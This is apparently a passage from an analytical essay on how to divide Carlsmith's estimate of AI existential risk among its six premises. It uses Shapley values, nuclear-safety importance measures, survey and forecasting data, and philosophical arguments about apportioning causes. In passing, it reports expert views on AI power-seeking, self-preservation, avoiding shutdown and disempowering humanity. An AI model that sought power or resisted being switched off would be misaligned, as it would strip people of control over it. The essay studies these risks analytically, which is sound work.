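If we leave out Thorstad again and combine the eight reviewers' answers at random, as Froolow did with the survey, the average product drops from 12.6% to 7.8%. The variance of ln P falls by half because the covariances between premises vanish. Power-Seeking's share rises from fourth largest to largest, at 35.7%, because the anonymous reviewer's 10% is no longer always combined with that reviewer's high numbers for other premises. We therefore can't use shuffled answers to find out what real people disagree about.

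Probabilities may not suit the subject at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that such estimates have little empirical evidence behind them and recommends that policymakers also use tools that express uncertainty without probability. That would be a sensible precaution, because the result for nine reviewers depends heavily on whether one of them says 0.1% or 1%. But the Shapley calculation needs a number for each premise.

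### Other ways to trace the disagreement

To find the sources of disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI debate 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other, although each could summarise the other's arguments well.

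The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI systems would find that they had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups. A Shapley share instead measures how much a premise contributes to a gap. Disempowerment can account for 64.9% of the log gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters even if no one knows of an observation that would settle it.

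The institute's findings also suggest reasons for that 64.9%. The groups disagreed about how quickly AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, and their probabilities of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

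Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, so someone who expects AI to take control over centuries must give Disempowerment a low probability. Part of that premise's share may therefore come from disagreement about how quickly AI would take control, rather than whether it would. The Good Judgment superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. This is consistent with a disagreement about speed, though that question and the one with the 2070 deadline define the technology differently.

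Surveys can test whether the pattern holds in a larger group. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
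| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |

The groups differ little on whether AI will develop a drive for control, which is close to Power-Seeking, but a great deal on whether people could switch it off, which is closer to Disempowerment. This agrees with the superforecaster results, although only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and 90% of the people Field contacted did not reply. Like the reviewers' table, the clusters are evidence that people who doubt one premise tend to doubt others. Field's averages can't be turned into Shapley shares, because agreement on a five-point scale is not a probability and the statements are not premises whose probabilities multiply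 to give the probability of a conclusion.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) works from arguments instead of numbers. It pairs chains of reasoning that reach opposite conclusions about AI and classifies the premises on which they diverge. Among 7,477 pairs about existential risk, causal claims made up 40.1% of the divergences and forecasts made up 25.7%.

The study then compares these figures with each type's share of all the premises. Claims about cause and effect make up 28.6% of the premises and forecasts only 10.7%, so forecasts are more than twice as common among the divergences as among the premises. Without this correction, a topic would look contentious just because many premises mention it. But the method counts divergences without measuring their size, so a dispute between 40% and 5% would count the same as one between 40% and 35%.

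Suitable data are scarce, even in other recent work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the risk as a product of four probabilities and gives a set of values for each of several well-known people. These values are the study's own rough guesses, chosen to match totals those people have mentioned. Shares calculated from them would only reflect those guesses, though they would look like a finding about, say, Geoffrey Hinton's disagreement with Yann LeCun.

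Language models could easily supply complete answers, but their answers vary too little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. For 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question, the range was 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was five times as large. A panel of models might still produce a plausible average, but it would lack most of the disagreement that a variance calculation is meant to divide.

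## Whether any share shows which premise drives the conclusion

The claim "Alignment Difficulty drives Carlsmith's 5%" could mean several things, some true and some false. People who discuss the argument often make claims like this. In a comment on *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, the article that introduced the Analytica version of the argument, the organiser of a workshop reported that APS systems carry "much of the weight in the assessment", because a sceptic could expect artificial general intelligence and still doubt that it would fit Carlsmith's definition of an APS system.

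If that claim is about where sceptics disagree with Carlsmith, the superforecasters are a counterexample, since they were more confident of Possibility than he was. But the participants may have meant that the definition of an APS system affects all six probabilities, since every premise is about such systems. That is probably true, but it can't be inferred from any premise's share.

Lawyers face the same ambiguity when several people contribute to one injury. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines what it can mean to say that one cause of a harm was more important than another, and whether courts could use such comparisons to divide responsibility.

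### What "drives" can mean

If driving the conclusion means being necessary for it, all six premises drive it equally, because Carlsmith's product falls from 5.14% to zero if any one of them is false.

"Drives" could also mean that the conclusion is sensitive to the premise, but then the answer depends on how we measure a small change. If an estimate rises by 1% of itself, say from 40% to 40.4%, the product also rises by 1%, whichever premise we change. If an estimate rises by one percentage point, premises with lower estimates matter more, because a point is a larger fraction of 40% than of 95%. We could also ask how much the product would rise if the premise became certain.

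| Premise | Fall if false | Rise if the estimate grows by 1% of itself | Rise per added point | Rise if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 5.14 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 2.8 |
| Incentives | 5.14 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 1.3 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 5.14 | 0.051 | 0.128 | 7.7 |
| Power-Seeking | 5.14 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 2.8 |
| Disempowerment | 5.14 | 0.051 | 0.128 | 7.7 |
| Catastrophe | 5.14 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.3 |

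(All changes are in percentage points of the product.)

A fairer comparison might use evidence of equal strength for each premise. Evidence that doubles a premise's odds would raise Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 57.1%, adding 2.2 percentage points to the product, but would raise Catastrophe only from 95% to 97.4%, adding 0.13 points.

Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment tie for first place on this measure and in the last two columns of the table. These three findings aren't independent, because the premise with the lowest estimate always ranks first on all three measures. If p is a premise's estimate and P is the product, the three rises are proportional to P/p, P(1 − p)/p and P(1 − p)/(1 + p), all of which shrink as p grows.

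One way to tell the meanings apart is to ask what would make a premise unimportant. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) recommends this for the inputs of statistical models, where "importance" can refer to association, predictive value, the workings of a model or a causal effect, and no one definition is universally correct. Making one of Carlsmith's premises certain wouldn't raise his estimate if he were already certain of it. Making the premise false would lower the estimate unless the catastrophe could happen just as easily without it. Someone who says that Alignment Difficulty drives the conclusion should be able to say whether finding no rise or finding no fall would prove them wrong.

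### The same measures in reliability engineering

Engineers who study nuclear power stations have official names for most of these measures. They calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities that parts fail, then use importance measures to rank the parts. Carlsmith's argument has the form of a system with backups, in which an accident happens only if every part fails. Each premise that comes true corresponds to the failure of one part.

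The rise per added point is Birnbaum's measure, which the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Rausand notes in *Component Importance* that a part's score does not depend on its own reliability. Alignment Difficulty's score of 0.128 is the product of the other five estimates, so it would be the same if Carlsmith put the premise at 4% or 90%. The measure is therefore an odd way to find out what his opinion about alignment contributes to the total.

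A premise's risk achievement worth is how much the risk estimate rises if that premise is made certain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the term as the increase in risk if a part has failed, stated as either a difference or a ratio. As a ratio, it is 2.5 each for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, 1.54 each for Possibility and Power-Seeking, 1.25 for Incentives and 1.05 for Catastrophe.

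Risk reduction worth is the decrease in risk if a part becomes perfectly reliable, and it is 5.14 points for every premise. Its ratio form doesn't work here because it divides by the remaining risk, which is zero. Rausand shows the same problem for systems with backups. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the fraction of the risk that disappears if an event cannot happen, which is 100% for every premise.

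*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined risk reduction worth to help engineers choose what to improve, and risk achievement worth to help them choose what to maintain. In Carlsmith's argument, perfecting any one safeguard would remove the whole 5.14%, so there is no best one to perfect. But losing a safeguard would raise the estimate most for the two premises he doubts most, because those doubts lower the product most.

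These two premises no longer tie once we consider how uncertain their estimates are. The NRC's uncertainty importance multiplies Birnbaum's measure by the standard deviation of the estimate. Carlsmith gave no ranges for the individual premises, but the spread of the eight reviewers' estimates is a rough substitute. Using that spread, uncertainty importance is 3.3 points for Disempowerment, 2.7 for Alignment Difficulty and 2.0 for Power-Seeking. The remaining premises score lower, with Catastrophe last at 0.8.

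Regulators have had to decide how much to rely on such rankings. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, told the NRC that the definition of importance is "somewhat arbitrary". Some operators rated a part highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely score was above 0.1, while others used different thresholds or gave more weight to risk achievement worth. All six of Carlsmith's premises would be highly significant by the 0.1 rule, but only Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment would pass a test requiring a risk achievement worth above 2.

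### How the Shapley value fits in

On the probability scale, a premise's Shapley value is the amount its probability falls from certainty, multiplied by the average of Birnbaum's measure as all six probabilities fall together from certainty to their estimates. For Alignment Difficulty, the measure drops from 1 to 0.128 during this fall. A Shapley share therefore depends on both how far the premise's probability has fallen and how sensitive the product was to it during the fall.

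Averaging over orders can also describe a physical process. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, consider a system whose parts fail one at a time, with every order equally likely and no repairs. A part's Shapley value is then the probability that its failure brings the system down. If the system has six parts and goes down only when all of them have failed, that probability is one sixth for each part, the same as each premise's share of the rise from false.

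The interpretation holds only if the parts fail in random order and are not repaired. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip give the example of a system that stops working once part 3 and at least one of parts 1 and 2 have failed. Without repairs, part 3's Shapley value is two thirds. With repairs, the probability that part 3 causes a breakdown ranges from about one half when the parts hardly ever fail to nearly 1 when they are almost always broken.

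Carlsmith's premises would not come true in random order either. A trillion dollars of damage would come before the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and systems have to be feasible before either can happen. If "drives" means being the last event needed for the catastrophe, then the premise that drives the conclusion is Disempowerment, or perhaps Catastrophe if we treat it as a separate event, whatever the six probabilities are.

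### Bricks and mortar

Some philosophers and biologists object to dividing a joint result at all. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin considers how much of a trait, such as a person's height, comes from genes and how much from the environment. Lewontin compares this to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

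Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, originally 1988) gives a case from physics in which the question does make sense. We can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical one, and neither force changes when the other is removed. If gravity pulls with 3 newtons and electricity with 1 newton in the same direction, gravity is responsible for three quarters of the acceleration.

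The argument against separate shares can be set out in four steps:

1. Several causes produce an effect together.
2. A cause has a share of its own only if it adds a definite amount, whatever the other causes are doing.
3. When causes interact, the amount that one of them adds depends on the others.
4. Interacting causes therefore have no shares of their own.

According to Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, philosophers and biologists widely accept this conclusion for individual cases, agreeing that neither genes nor environment deserves special credit for a trait in a single individual. They still disagree about populations, where one factor may be responsible for more of the variation than the other.

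### Does the argument apply to premises?

The first step needs some adjustment, because not all premises are causes. Possibility is a precondition, and Catastrophe may be a judgement about how bad an event would be. The 5.14% is also a number that Carlsmith calculated, not an event that something caused. But the later steps depend only on how the contributions combine, so they could apply to a calculation as well as to a wall.

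The third step is clearly true of Carlsmith's premises on the probability scale, because the effect of each estimate depends on which others are already in place.

On the log-probability scale, each premise contributes the same amount whatever order the premises are added in. Lewontin objects to dividing an effect among its causes, but he allows an exception for causes whose effects simply add up, so someone could argue that taking logarithms brings the premises under that exception.

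A rectangle shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Its area is its width times its height, so the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the width and the height. If the rectangle is 2 feet wide and 8 feet high, the height accounts for 75% of that sum. If we measure in inches, the height accounts for 59%. The percentages differ because the first calculation compares the rectangle with one a foot square and the second compares it with one an inch square, so neither measures how much of the area is due to the height.

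Taking logarithms removes the interaction between the premises, but the shares still depend on what each premise is compared with. Unlike a length, a probability has no units to change, and certainty is always 1. But a logarithm measured from 1 still compares each premise with certainty, and someone who prefers to compare each premise with 50% will get different shares.

The argument therefore shows that the shares cannot measure how much of the 5.14% belongs to Alignment Difficulty, because no fact about Carlsmith's estimate determines that amount. It does not rule out using the shares to divide the difference between 5.14% and some other figure.

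### The defence from the axioms

A defender of Shapley shares can reject the second step. A premise's contribution may vary from one order to another, but we can still average it, and Shapley proved that only one way of averaging satisfies his four axioms. The shares also divide a definite quantity, the difference between the product of Carlsmith's published estimates and the product of the superforecasters'.

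In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) finds this kind of division behind a well-known theorem about natural selection, the standard economic analysis of wage gaps between groups, and the method that trains neural networks. If a quantity is b times x, its change splits exactly into the change in x times the old b, plus the change in b times the new x. This split corresponds to changing x first, and the Shapley value averages it with the split that changes b first.

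Frank also says that the split only describes a change and that a causal reading needs further assumptions. Lewontin is more critical. He complains that geneticists who could not divide a person's height divided people's deviations from the average instead, and hardly noticed that this was a different question. The defence of Shapley shares similarly switches from dividing an estimate to dividing the difference between two estimates. This is harmless if the author names both estimates, but "Alignment Difficulty accounts for 30.9%" leaves one of them out.

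The Shapley axioms determine how to average each premise's contributions, but not which starting point, scale or list of premises to use. Changing the starting point or the list can change which premise ranks first. Shapley's proof doesn't support any of these choices, though a reader who hears that the shares are "the unique fair division" may think it does.

The symmetry axiom is also open to question because it ignores the order of Carlsmith's premises. Following that order gives a division with a clearer meaning than the Shapley value. For example, his running product falls by 35 percentage points at Possibility and by 13 at Incentives. Each fall is the probability that that premise is the first to be false.

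| Premise | Shapley value, in points of the fall from certainty | Probability that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 14.6 | 35.0% |
| Incentives | 7.9 | 13.0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 28.0 | 31.2% |
| Power-Seeking | 14.6 | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 28.0 | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 1.9 | 0.3% |
| Total | 94.9 | 94.9% |

Possibility ranks first in the second column. The most likely single reason that Carlsmith's scenario won't happen by 2070 is that nobody will be able to build APS systems affordably. Disempowerment drops from a tie for first place to fourth, because an earlier premise usually fails first.

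The second column violates the symmetry axiom, since it gives very different figures to Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, which are both at 40%. But it describes mutually exclusive events, and people in 2070 could in principle find out which one had happened. Lewontin thinks it can be worthwhile to find out which of several alternative causes was at work, and the second column fits that task. He distinguishes it from the task of dividing an effect among causes that work together, which is what the Shapley value does.

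The drawback is that the figures depend on the order of the premises. If Carlsmith had listed them differently, different premises would be the first to fail. Shapley's axioms are a good reason to prefer his value when the order has no meaning, such as the order in which estimates from one set replace those from another. They are a weaker reason when someone wants to know why Carlsmith thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen.

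### Learning about a premise and acting on it

Readers may want shares to help them make a decision, but a premise's share is different from the value of finding out whether the premise is true and from the effect of doing something about it.

Suppose a government that accepts Carlsmith's numbers can ban APS systems. The ban would remove the risk, but the government considers its drawbacks as bad as a 10% chance of catastrophe. The risk is 5.14% on those numbers, so the government would decide against the ban. Before deciding, it could pay for research to find out whether one of the premises is true. It could also skip the ban and fund one of three hypothetical programmes. The first would lower Incentives from 80% to 40%, the second would lower Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 30%, and the third would lower Disempowerment from 40% to 36%.

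| | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the log fall from certainty | 7.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Value of learning whether it is true | 0 | 1.1 points | 0 |
| Reduction in risk from the programme | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Learning that Incentives is true would raise the risk only to 6.4%, so the government still wouldn't impose the ban, and the research would have made no difference. Learning that Alignment Difficulty is true would raise the risk to 12.8%. The government would then impose the ban and be 2.8 points better off. The chance of getting this answer is 40%, so the research is worth 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.1 points. Disempowerment is also estimated at 40%, but it concerns what happens after a trillion dollars of damage, and a ban would be too late by the time anyone knew the answer.

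The programme for Incentives does the most good because it halves the estimate, even though this premise has by far the smallest share of the three. Its advantage shrinks if we include the route on which people build dangerous systems without strong incentives, because some of the risk would move to that route. The programme would then lower the estimate by about 1.6 points instead of 2.6, which is still more than the other two programmes would.

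Looking at premises one at a time can also hide their value in combination. If the ban were as bad as a 15% chance of catastrophe, learning only that Possibility is true, or only that Alignment Difficulty is true, would not change the decision. Learning that both are true would raise the estimated risk to 19.8% and justify the ban. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly warned the NRC that a group of parts may be significant even if no single part is.

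Lewontin's main practical complaint was that people treated shares of variation as a guide to intervention. Even if genes account for all of a trait's variation in a population, a simple change in the environment may still transform the trait. He gives the example of inherited disorders of metabolism, which would be incurable if this were not so. Similarly, if two people disagree only about Incentives, that premise accounts for 100% of the gap between their estimates, but a policy that halved the chance of Disempowerment would halve both estimates.

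Settling a disagreement about one premise can also move two people's totals further apart. If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's lower number for Alignment Difficulty and kept their other numbers, their product would fall from 0.21% to 0.14%, and his estimate would be 36 times theirs instead of 25 times.

The Advisory Committee advised the NRC to judge each option by its effect on the risk itself, and to use importance measures where that effect is hard to calculate. For the government's three programmes, this means comparing reductions of 2.6, 1.3 and 0.5 points, or the corrected 1.6 for Incentives, rather than the shares.
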